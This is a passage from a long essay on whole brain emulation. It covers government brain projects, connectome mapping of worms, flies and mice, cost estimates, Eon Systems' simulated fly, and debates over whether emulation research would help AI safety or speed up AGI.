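Interest in the strategy returned in 2023, when rapid progress in language models convinced many people that AGI might be close. That year the Foresight Institute, a charity in California, held a workshop on whether researchers could speed up emulation enough for it to arrive before AGI. *Neurons to Networks*, a Devcon talk notice, credits the institute with a pioneering role in early discussion of emulation, which it supported with fellowships, prizes and grants.

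Shorter AI timelines made a safer alternative seem more urgent but left less time to build one. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple said in 2023 that he had seen a concrete plan that, with unlimited funding, might produce human uploads before 2040. Even that would be too late if AGI arrived in the early 2030s. An emulation that arrived in time might not stay useful for long. Tallinn had already doubted in 2019 that emulation could help people keep up with AI and, according to Wiley, compared it to helping horses compete with cars.

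Max Schons began researching emulation in this period. He wrote for Asimov Press that he mainly hoped to make AI safer, because an AI whose thought and behaviour came directly from human brains might share human values. He has since become less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing, and now puts more weight on emulation as a scientific tool.

In April 2023, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain to make AI safer, argued that a narrower kind of work, *connectomics* (mapping the connections between neurons), would help with safety much more than it would speed up AI. His argument depends on a division between two parts of the brain.

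One part is the cortex, the folded outer layer, which Byrnes believes runs a fairly uniform learning method throughout. A company that worked out this method might be able to build a dangerous AI with it. But because the same kinds of circuit recur across the cortex, neuroscientists can study them in small samples, and they have already published many thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A complete map would add little. It would also be a snapshot, which might, in principle, show what an animal had learned but not how the animal learned it.

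The other part, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, contains the basic drives, such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. He thinks it consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, mostly deep in the brain, each with its own job. Laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so describing them all at that rate would take centuries. A connectome would show how the groups connect and which ones deserve study first. If researchers learned how the brain makes people care about one another, they might be able to build something similar into an AI.

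Byrnes was therefore defending brain maps more than emulation. He doubts that anyone could run a brain without first understanding it. His example is the 1972 video game Pong, which he says even the fastest modern computer can't run in real time if it simulates the circuitry transistor by transistor. Following his argument would mean funding the imaging part of Salamon and Shulman's list rather than the theory of how neurons learn. That is probably the safest way to divide the field, but it leaves unsolved the part they considered the bottleneck.

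### Partial brain emulations

A long 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, argued that trying to emulate a whole person is likely to do more harm than good. Its author is almost certainly Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts there as TsviBT and has written about helping to produce the paper *Logical Induction* and about raising money for research on human intelligence. In the discussion of the post, its author acknowledges co-authoring that paper and recommends the same kind of research.

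The author agrees with Salamon and Shulman that a true emulation would in a sense be an AI with human values, and well worth its risks, but objects to the process of developing one. A *partial brain emulation* is a working model of some part or function of a brain, and could be as small as a model of one neuron that stays accurate for days. Progress towards a whole brain will be slow and uneven, because some cells are easier to reach, some processes are faster and some circuits are simpler than others. Researchers will therefore have many useful partial emulations long before they can emulate a whole person, and AI developers, who are good at turning such pieces into products, will use them first.

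Gaps in the emulation make the problem worse. Suppose a laboratory has accurate models of most of a brain but can't measure how its connections change over hours. It could train a neural network to fill the gap. But success at a task is much easier to measure than likeness to a particular human, so the training would tend to produce something capable and not very human. The result might behave like the original person for thirty seconds, then drift away as its artificial learning method took over, leaving the laboratory with a more powerful AI instead of a trusted person.

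The post also considers some ways to avoid this. A laboratory could keep everything secret until the emulation was finished, but a project that large would need many people for many years, and some of what they knew would get out. It could copy the brain without trying to understand it, but the same tools would then copy a small piece of cortex just as well. Or it could leave out long-term learning. That would avoid revealing the most dangerous knowledge, but the emulation could then do only short tasks, which language models already do.

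One commenter objected that AI companies make rapid progress without help from neuroscience. The author replied that the emulation strategy assumes human brains can do something important that AI can't. If so, a project that got close to copying a brain would have put that ability into a computer before it had emulated a whole person. If AI already had the ability, emulations would bring no decisive advantage.

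This reply is strong against anyone who wants emulations to outthink AI, but weaker against someone who wants them mainly because they are trustworthy. An emulated auditor who was no cleverer than the AI systems she inspected could still be useful if people had better reason to believe her reports. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether they would, since emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI.

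Byrnes agreed with the post about organisations that aim for a full human emulation, but objected to treating all brain research alike. He would accept a small risk of speeding up AI in return for a good chance of learning how to make it safe. The author distrusts such trade-offs because earlier AI safety researchers proposed similar ones and, in the author's view, sped up AI without solving the safety problem.

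The historical evidence supports neither side. The author admits that neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough yet. Koene and Sandberg had been less worried in 2019, concluding that emulation might depend on copying low-level processes in neurons, which need not reveal how intelligence works. They may be right about a project that succeeds by copying alone, but their argument would be weaker for one that has to fill gaps by training.

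### How much is a day worth?

The 2026 memo estimates that investing 100 million dollars in emulation before AGI exists would bring AGI forward by about a day. This estimate is based on the claims that neuroscience as a whole contributes little to AI progress and that emulation would be a small part of the relevant neuroscience.

That figure is an average, so it is compatible with the worry about partial emulations. Losing one day for certain has the same average as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing nearly three years. The post predicts the second pattern, with almost no effect until someone discovers an important part of how the brain learns. The amount of money is also far smaller than an emulation programme would need. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, 10 billion dollars would bring AGI forward by about a hundred days.

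The expected benefit is so small that losing even a day could outweigh it. The memo puts the benefit at 0.003 percentage points less risk of catastrophe per billion dollars, or about three chances in a million for $100 million. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that an extra year to prepare for AGI would reduce the risk by one percentage point. Losing a day would then add about 27 chances in a million, nine times the benefit. If an extra year reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out.

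## 2013 to 2024: Government brain projects and the first complete map of an adult fly's brain

Governments had the money to attempt emulation, unlike the people debating whether to build it before AI. The European Union and the United States each announced a large brain research programme in 2013, followed by Japan in 2014 and China in 2021. The founder of the European programme said it would simulate a whole human brain within ten years. That made states look likely to develop emulation first, but most of the programmes' money went to other things.

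| Programme | Dates | Money | Main aim | Who could use the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project (EU) | 2013 to 2023 | 607 million euros | Shared computing tools for brain research and, at first, a simulated human brain | Researchers in any country, with checks on personal data |
| BRAIN Initiative (US) | 2013, with plans to run until 2026 | Over 3 billion dollars by 2023 | Better tools for recording and mapping brains | Researchers in any country, through archives where grant-holders must deposit data |
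| Brain/MINDS (Japan) | From 2014 | About 40 billion yen planned for the first ten years | Maps of the marmoset brain, to help explain human brain disease | Anyone, for much of the data, through a public website |
| China Brain Project | From 2021 | About 5 billion yuan planned for the first five years | Understanding cognition, treating brain disease and developing brain-inspired computing | Depends on the laboratory, and the state limits exports of sensitive data |

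The American BRAIN Initiative develops tools to catalogue, monitor and measure the brain, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. One of its main results is a catalogue of the cell types in a mouse's brain. Chinese teams have published a similar catalogue for the macaque cortex, and Japanese teams have traced long nerve pathways in the marmoset, a small monkey. None of the three countries' programmes aimed to copy a person. Their work would help someone model the parts of a brain, but it doesn't show how all of one individual's neurons connect.

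IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid for work much closer to emulation. According to Lab Manager, scientists recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched films, then cut the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices and photographed them with electron microscopes. This let them compare what the neurons did with how they connected, for roughly a five-hundredth of the brain. They released the data publicly despite the intelligence funding.

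### Why the Human Brain Project fell short

The Human Brain Project grew partly out of the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Lausanne in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain. Schons reports that Blue Brain published partial models of a rat's brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons, about 2 per cent of the total. Nobody had a wiring map for that much tissue, so the modellers had to assume many of the connections, and the result was a plausible piece of rat brain rather than a copy of any particular rat's.

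Markram then founded the Human Brain Project and said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. The grant proposal gave no such date. It promised a shared computing system and, eventually, "to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", as Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues recount in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (2024). None of these goals involved copying a particular person, so even a successful simulation of a typical brain would have lacked any individual's memories or professional training, such as a lawyer's.

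The project was in trouble within a year. In 2014 Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists initially signed a protest letter, and the total eventually reached several hundred. A mediation committee told the project to choose a few concrete goals it could reach in the time available. Its board voted to replace the three executives with a larger body, and most of the later effort went into tools, data and computing services.

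The Human Brain Project's funding also fell short, at 607 million euros rather than the billion first promised. Pipa and colleagues describe all of it as EU funding, but Scientific American puts the EU's share at 406 million, and the project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* confirms that the total includes contributions from partners.

Even with better management and the full billion, the project would not have produced the simulated human brain Markram described. It had no wiring map of a human brain and no way to make one. Computing was also a limit. While the project was still running, The Conversation's *The Human Brain Project* reported that the best software on the fastest supercomputers could simulate only 1 per cent of a human brain. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not involved, doubted that the project would have won its funding without such an ambitious goal.

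The Human Brain Project did much better as a research service. Its platform, EBRAINS, had 8,475 returning users at 1,491 institutions when the project ended. Its atlas of the human brain covers around 200 regions and combines data from several dead people's brains to show how anatomy varies. This is useful in medicine, but averaging removes the details of any one brain.

The project came closest to modelling individuals with its "digital twins", which combine a patient's brain scans with a mathematical model. A French trial recruited 356 people with epilepsy to test whether such models help surgeons find where seizures start. But the scans are far too coarse to show synapses, so a hospital with a patient's digital twin has nothing like a copy of the patient.

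### A wiring map without a working worm

A wiring map alone would not have been enough either. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has yet built a convincing digital worm.

OpenWorm, a largely volunteer project, began trying to simulate the worm in the 2010s. According to *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015), it aimed to reproduce the worm's behaviour in a range of surroundings, and published its code and data as it went along. The volunteers connected a model of the nervous system to a simulated body that moves through fluid or gel. But they didn't know how detailed the model of each neuron had to be, so *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) presented software that can generate the same network at several levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom had faced the same uncertainty about the human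 brain ten years earlier, and it was still unresolved for an animal with 302 neurons.

Neurons can influence cells they don't touch by releasing chemicals that drift to those cells, and a wiring diagram doesn't show this. In August 2025, The Transmitter's *C. elegans* reported that wiring maps look little like maps of which neurons influence each other, but can still help predict activity. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* explains that a model of the whole worm would require several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated on many animals.

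BAAIWorm, from the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, used more of this evidence. Its developers gave the neurons realistic shapes and fitted the network to recordings of worm activity. The model brain moves a virtual body, and the movement changes what the brain senses next. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. But it has only 136 neurons, according to a passage from the paper that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduced. The team published its code, and the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* links to it. Schons considers the behaviour of both digital worms limited and often inaccurate.

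Realistic movement can also mislead. In 2026, researchers connected a model of the worm's wiring to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial network to turn activity in the model's motor neurons into leg movements, and the simulated fly walked much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. A company that used training to fill gaps in a human emulation could be misled in the same way.

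### Mapping the fly

An adult fruit fly has more than 450 times as many neurons as the worm. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The FlyWire project produced the map from the brain of a single female.

An earlier team had sliced the brain, photographed it with an electron microscope and put the images in the public domain. FlyWire's software lined up the images and traced each neuron from slice to slice. Tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one, so people had to check the results. Fly laboratories corrected the neurons they were interested in, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the rest, with help from amateur volunteers. The whole job took about 33 person-years. When proofreaders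 checked 826 neurons again, the agreement score between the two versions was 99.2 per cent by volume.

The map is less complete for synapses. Software found about 130 million of them, but FlyWire could attach only 45 per cent of the receiving ends to a corrected neuron, because many lie on thin twigs that nobody had joined to the rest of their neuron. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore usually count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses. The map also leaves out electrical junctions, which the images are not sharp enough to show.

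Strong connections in the FlyWire map largely match those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, so researchers can use one fly's map to study others. But the match is poor for the main neurons of the mushroom body, a region flies need to learn and remember smells. Preserving a particular fly's memories would probably require mapping that fly's own brain.

### Running the map

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer model built from an earlier version of the connectome that had 127,400 neurons. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* explains that most of the neurons missing from that version were light-sensing cells.

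Their model neuron works like a leaky bucket. Incoming pulses fill it, the contents drain away, and it fires if the level gets high enough. Let v be the neuron's voltage above its resting level and g the input that drives it, both in millivolts. With time in milliseconds, the equations are:

dv/dt = (g − v)/20

dg/dt = −g/5

When another neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 for each synapse between the two. It rises if the other neuron is excitatory and falls if it is inhibitory. When v reaches 7, the neuron fires and returns to rest. In this model, a single pulse would need to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most connections in the fly have fewer than ten synapses, so a neuron usually fires only when many pulses arrive close together.

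Shiu and colleagues took the other numbers from earlier work and adjusted only the 0.275. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would produce about 80 per cent of the maximum response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. The response to sugar was therefore partly built in, but it also depended on the wiring. The real connectome activated MN9 in every run, whereas a version with randomly shuffled connection strengths did so in only one of 100.

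The researchers then stimulated the model's neurons for sensing sugar, water and bitter substances, and a less familiar group of taste neurons called Ir94e. They also silenced model neurons one at a time to see which were necessary for the feeding response. To test the predictions, they engineered flies so that light could switch chosen neurons on or off.

The result for Ir94e neurons is among the most impressive, because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to salt. The model predicted that they would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, and real flies behaved that way.

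The model also did well on grooming. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, other neurons blocked the second group's signal, an effect that the direct connections alone don't reveal.

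### What the 95 per cent measures

The claim that the model predicts a fly's behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy has spread widely. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* repeats it without explaining what was measured. The figure probably comes from a test of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. For each type, Shiu and colleagues checked whether stimulating it activated MN9 in the model, and whether switching it on with light made real flies extend the proboscis.

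| | Real flies extended it | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Shiu and colleagues say only that its accuracy on this test was above 90 per cent. Most types have no effect on the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall score.

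The model was right on 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, or 84 per cent if the 106-type test is excluded. That is very good for a model with such simple neurons. But the predictions concern which neurons take part in a few reflexes, not what a fly will do over a day.

In the model, a neuron never fires unless something stimulates it, so the model can't represent a neuron that works by quieting another neuron that is normally active. This may be why it got a cell type named Phantom wrong. It also missed the role of another type, Usnea, which seems to depend on slower chemical signals that the model leaves out.

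The model doesn't simulate hunger. It also can't learn, so by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues it is not even a minimal emulation. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that the company's later version, which has a virtual body, has the same gaps.

### The price of a mouse

The next big step is to map a whole mouse brain. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical charity Wellcome, recommends doing this within 10 to 15 years. According to Asimov Press, the report estimates that the work would take up to 17 years and cost 200 to 300 million dollars for imaging and 7 to 21 billion dollars for human proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years.

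*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds about 800 million dollars for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. Proofreading would then account for 86 to 95 per cent of the total. Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, is developing a cheaper method and so has an interest in drawing attention to this cost, but the figures come from Wellcome.

Wellcome expected the proofreading to take about 100,000 person-years, which seems plausible given that FlyWire's took 33. A mouse brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and scaling by neuron count gives 16,500 person-years. But mouse neurons are much larger, and the whole brain is about 6,500 times the size of a fly's. Scaling by size gives more than 200,000 person-years.

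The low end of the proofreading estimate is about ten times the Human Brain Project's total spending. A rich state could afford this, but it would have to employ 10,000 people for ten years and could hardly keep that secret. If software did the proofreading instead, the remaining cost would be about a billion dollars, which a large company could pay. Newer estimates for the whole map are around 100 million dollars.

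A human brain is about 1,300 times larger than a mouse's, according to the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today*. At Wellcome's prices, imaging a human brain would cost 260 to 390 billion dollars, not including the cost of tracing its neurons. Unless imaging becomes far cheaper, only a very large state or a group of states could make the first human map.

### Public money and shared maps

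Governments paid for most of these programmes but didn't keep the results to themselves. Anyone can download the FlyWire connectome. Shiu and colleagues ran their model with free software, and simulating one second of brain activity took about five minutes on a single processor thread. A foreign government or a student with a laptop can therefore repeat some of their experiments.

Private groups shared their maps too. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, employed the team that photographed the fly's brain. Google Research worked with Harvard to map a cubic millimetre of human brain and released the result in 2021.

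This openness also let companies use work that the public had funded. Shiu moved to Eon Systems, a private company that combined the fly model with a virtual body other researchers had published. The taxpayers and charities that funded the connectome have no special say over what Eon builds with it, and neither Eon nor any government can stop a competitor from using the same map.

Wellcome expected only a handful of centres worldwide to be able to image a whole mouse brain, although many laboratories could help with the later software work. If the same were true of human brains, a few institutions would decide whom to scan first, even if every laboratory had the software to run an emulation.

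The record of sharing is a good reason to expect that methods and animal maps will continue to spread, but it is much weaker evidence that human scans will. A fly's connectome has almost no commercial value, contains no private information and earns its makers more credit when others use it. A working scan of a skilled engineer could be worth billions and would contain everything she remembered. Any owner who hoped to sell her work or feared that a rival state would copy her would want to keep the scan secret, and privacy law would support that.

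## 2025 and 2026: The groups working toward emulation and what each would control

Nobody yet has a scan from which a human brain could be emulated, and few people are trying to make one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if everyone in related parts of neuroscience, hardware and software is included. They work in university laboratories, charities and small companies, and no group has everything a human emulation would need. Control of the first human emulation will therefore depend on who can bring together the brains, maps, models and computers that different groups now hold.

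### A shortage of data

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same research, the main obstacle to emulation is a shortage of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. A model of even one simple neuron contains hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing. A wiring map doesn't determine most of these numbers, so modellers set them by recording neurons in a living animal and adjusting the model until it behaves like the recorded neurons.

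Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. Asimov Press reports that the best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* capture about half its neurons while researchers hold it still, and less than a third while it crawls, because its head swings too fast for the software to follow. In a mouse, laboratories can record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million of its neurons 200 times a second would take 700 times as many measurements, and recording a human brain at that rate would take 860,000 times as many as current mouse recordings. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and microscopes see only a little way into it. Schons therefore expects that nobody will soon record every cell in a mammal's brain.

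Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around this. Researchers would record a small animal's brain, map the same brain, and work out how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour. They could then apply that rule to larger brains, which they can map but can't fully record. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, has started with a larval zebrafish, recording 70,000 of its neurons and then scanning its brain. The project has cost more than 10 million dollars since 2019. Schons calls inferring activity from structure speculative. If it fails, a complete map of a human brain won't be enough to emulate that brain.

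Schons gives these estimates, which he describes as optimistic:

| Brain | First complete map | First emulation | Date of the emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | Already done for the fly | About 100 million dollars | Within three to eight years |
| Mouse | 100 million to a few hundred million dollars | About 1 billion dollars | 2030s |
| Human | About 100 billion dollars | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

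The cost estimates for a human are inconsistent, because the map alone would cost more than the whole emulation. Schons gets the 100 billion for the map by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, so the lower estimate for the emulation presumably depends on methods becoming cheaper. He also says that the emulations could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse emulation could come ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later. The first human emulation might therefore not arrive until the 2090s.

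None of these estimates is for a copy of a particular person. Schons expects the builders to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, with nobody's memories or personality. It would not be a whole brain emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and its owner would have to educate it before it could practise contract law. The owner could then copy it as easily as Hanson's lawyer, so the economy Hanson describes might still follow after some years of schooling. But an owner who wanted a trusted official could not emulate someone with a thirty-year record of honesty, and would have to bring up a new mind without knowing whether it would prove trustworthy.

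### Three ways to make a map cheaper

In 2023, Wellcome put the cost of mapping a mouse's brain in the billions, mainly because people would have to correct the traced neurons by hand. Schons now thinks the map could take about five years and cost $100 million because of three advances.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show finer detail. Technicians soak the brain in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and stretches the tissue. Light microscopes normally can't show details smaller than about 200 nanometres. If the tissue expands 20-fold in every direction, they can distinguish parts that were originally 10 nanometres apart, which is fine enough to trace neurons. The volume grows 8,000-fold, so a mouse's brain would fill about three and a half litres and a human brain 8 to 12 cubic metres, though laboratories would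 expand it in pieces.

Light microscopes also show colour, so technicians can stain particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse. This provides some of the information about a neuron's behaviour that electron microscopes miss. It may eventually matter more than the lower price, because predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure will probably require those molecular details.

E11 Bio, the non-profit where Payne works, uses colour to make neurons easier to tell apart. Each neuron produces its own combination of marker proteins, called a *barcode*, and coloured antibodies make the combination visible. If a neuron's fibre disappears at a damaged spot and a fibre with the same barcode appears on the other side, software can join the two. Twenty proteins, each either present or absent, would give about a million combinations. A mouse has far more neurons than that, but neurons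 at opposite ends of the brain can share a barcode without being confused.

Neurons have to make the barcode proteins while they are alive, so researchers first deliver the genes for them, usually with a virus. A human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan. Brains already in storage can't be barcoded, so mapping them will require another method.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, improves the tracing software. According to Asimov Press, correcting one fly neuron takes a person 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Google trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, to learn how real neurons branch and curve. For each possible join between two fragments, the network scores how much the result looks like a real cell. This cuts the human work by a factor of about 80.

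If that factor held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's 7 to 21 billion dollars for human correction would fall to about 90 to 260 million. Correction alone could then use up Schons's 100 million. Later in the same essay he puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions, which seems the safer figure. For a map to cost 100 million, barcodes or better software would probably have to remove nearly all the remaining human work, and expansion would have to make the imaging much cheaper.

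At the lower price, many more groups could attempt a mouse brain than the handful of centres Wellcome had expected. A laboratory could use cheaper light microscopes, but it would still want Google's software or something equally good.

### Eon's fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Futurism reports that Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder, called the fly the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours. He described it as a copy of a biological brain making a body move.

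Eon Systems claims less in its own technical account. The brain is mainly the model that Shiu and colleagues built from the FlyWire connectome. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that university researchers had already published. Eon's contribution was to connect the two.

Every 15 milliseconds, the program checks what the simulated fly is touching or tasting and activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. After that activity spreads through the model's wiring, the program reads a few *descending neurons*, which carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them. The program passes the activity it reads to the body software as simple instructions. For example, one neuron sets the walking speed, and two others control turning.

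Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model sends a command like "go forward", and a ready-made walking controller in the body software moves the six legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into leg movements, but Eon simulated none of them. Its engineers also chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. The simulated fly also has a vision model, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly changes what the fly does.

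The connectome therefore did contribute to the result by turning simulated sugar and dust into feeding and grooming commands, as it had in the 2024 model without a body. The lifelike movements in the video make the result look much more complete than it is, but they came mostly from the body software.

Neuroscientists objected that Eon had not shown how much the fly's wiring mattered. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia argued in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded to Eon's announcement by posting its experiment with a worm's wiring and a fly's body. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested shuffling the connections at random to see whether the fly behaves the same way. Shiu, who now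 leads Eon's engineering, agreed that the simulated fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Outsiders could not run that check on Eon's own system. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain model, which was already public in similar form, but not for the link between brain and body. Accounts of how Eon joined the parts also differ. The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, while Eon mentions only controllers trained to imitate real flies and connections chosen by hand.

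Keeping the code private gave Eon little protection from competitors. Chemical Mind's *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how one person rebuilt part of the system in about three days, using Eon's description and public software. The resulting fly was cruder than Eon's and shuffled forwards in small hops.

### The promised mouse

The Decoder reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years, which would mean by March 2028. Wissner-Gross wrote that the step from fly to mouse was a question "of scale, not of kind". But no mouse connectome exists yet, whereas Eon could download one for the fly. According to M2now's *Flies In The Machine*, the company is still collecting the maps and recordings it needs.

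The American government's mouse-brain mapping programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of one brain by 2028. Schons thinks mapping a whole brain would take about five years even with all three new methods, and expects the emulation in the 2030s. Eon could probably meet its date only by guessing most of the wiring from samples, as Blue Brain did with its rat.

A mouse emulation would also need plasticity, which Eon's fly lacks. Plasticity matters little for a reflex such as feeding, but without it the emulation could not learn to navigate a maze and would lack much of a mouse's normal behavior.

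Whether such a model counts as an emulation depends on a definition that has changed. The October 2025 version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* required full plasticity even for a minimal emulation. The final version's online summary (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, varied cell types, simple model neurons and realistic timing, but does not mention plasticity. By that list, Eon's fly comes much closer to qualifying. Shiu is one of the report's five authors and owns shares in Eon, which the report discloses. An outside standard would be more convincing. Carboncopies, the foundation that held the 2019 workshop, is developing a test in which researchers try to reconstruct artificial brains whose wiring the organisers know.

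### The male fly

On 3 September 2026, after about ten years of work, Janelia, Google and their partners released a connectome of a male fruit fly with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Unlike the FlyWire map, the new map includes the nerve cord, so modellers could now try to replace some of Eon's walking software with the fly's own wiring.

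Anyone can download the map, and within two weeks people had posted videos of fly brains apparently playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber, controlling a robot and trading cryptocurrency. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the projects with public code and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that training had fitted it to a single song. Like Brunton's worm, the fly moved convincingly mainly because of training added to the wiring.

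Google also helped with another map, from a study led by Columbia University, that bears more directly on plasticity. Researchers mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish and combined the wiring with other evidence to model how that circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain call this the most complete explanation yet of how learning works in a vertebrate's brain. The study covers one small circuit, but it suggests that a static map can help explain learning when researchers combine it with other data.

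Google and its partners also plan to finish a zebrafish's brain and map part of a mouse's. Januszewski and Jain say modelling the human brain remains out of reach, and they present all this work as a way to understand brains and treat disease.

### Groups that want something else

Much more money goes to people who study brains for other reasons. Flourish, a start-up co-founded by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, raised $500 million in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). That is at least five times what Schons thinks a fly emulation would cost. About a fifth of Flourish's money came from Jeff Bezos, and the other investors include GV, a venture fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

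Flourish wants to build AI that uses much less energy. It plans to study cortical columns, small repeated groups of neurons in the cortex, in its own laboratory and electron microscopes. It also hopes to sell a model that can learn continuously on phones and other consumer devices. A company that worked out how cortical columns learn would have some of the knowledge emulation still lacks, and would use it to improve AI even if nobody wanted an emulation. This is very close to what TsviBT feared from partial brain emulations.

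The Stanford Digital Brain Project is further from emulation, though it sounds closer. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the university announced the project on 2 November 2026, with money from private donors and no published budget. Over five years, the researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain recordings from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each, and train an AI model to predict brain activity. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presented a model with a similar purpose in March.

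Stanford's scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields from outside the head, at a resolution of about a millimetre. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains around 16,000 neurons, so the recordings can't show what any single neuron is doing. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that a model trained on enough of this data could predict activity in finer detail than the scanners record. Even if the hypothesis is right, the model would be a simulation, not an emulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

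The term "digital twin" can also suggest a copy of one person. A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick uses the term only for a model of a specific living person that changes as new measurements arrive, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Zhang's team argues that measurement limits such a model more than computing does, much as Zanichelli and colleagues found for emulation.

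Other money goes directly to medicine. The Allen Institute, a research charity in Seattle, started a $400 million programme in June 2026 to develop treatments for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and similar diseases. KNKX's *We finally know enough about how the brain breaks* (2026) reports that half the money comes from the institute and a quarter from the Bezos family. The Allen Institute (2026) promises to share the data openly. Emulation researchers may be able to use the programme's descriptions of human brain cells, but it will not produce a wiring map of anyone's brain.

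### Brains in storage

Brain preservation companies have no maps or models, but they hope to store customers' brains until somebody can scan them. Formosa Deportiva published a survey of the industry, which includes about half a dozen firms. Nectome became known in 2018, when Sam Altman of OpenAI paid $10,000 to join its waiting list.

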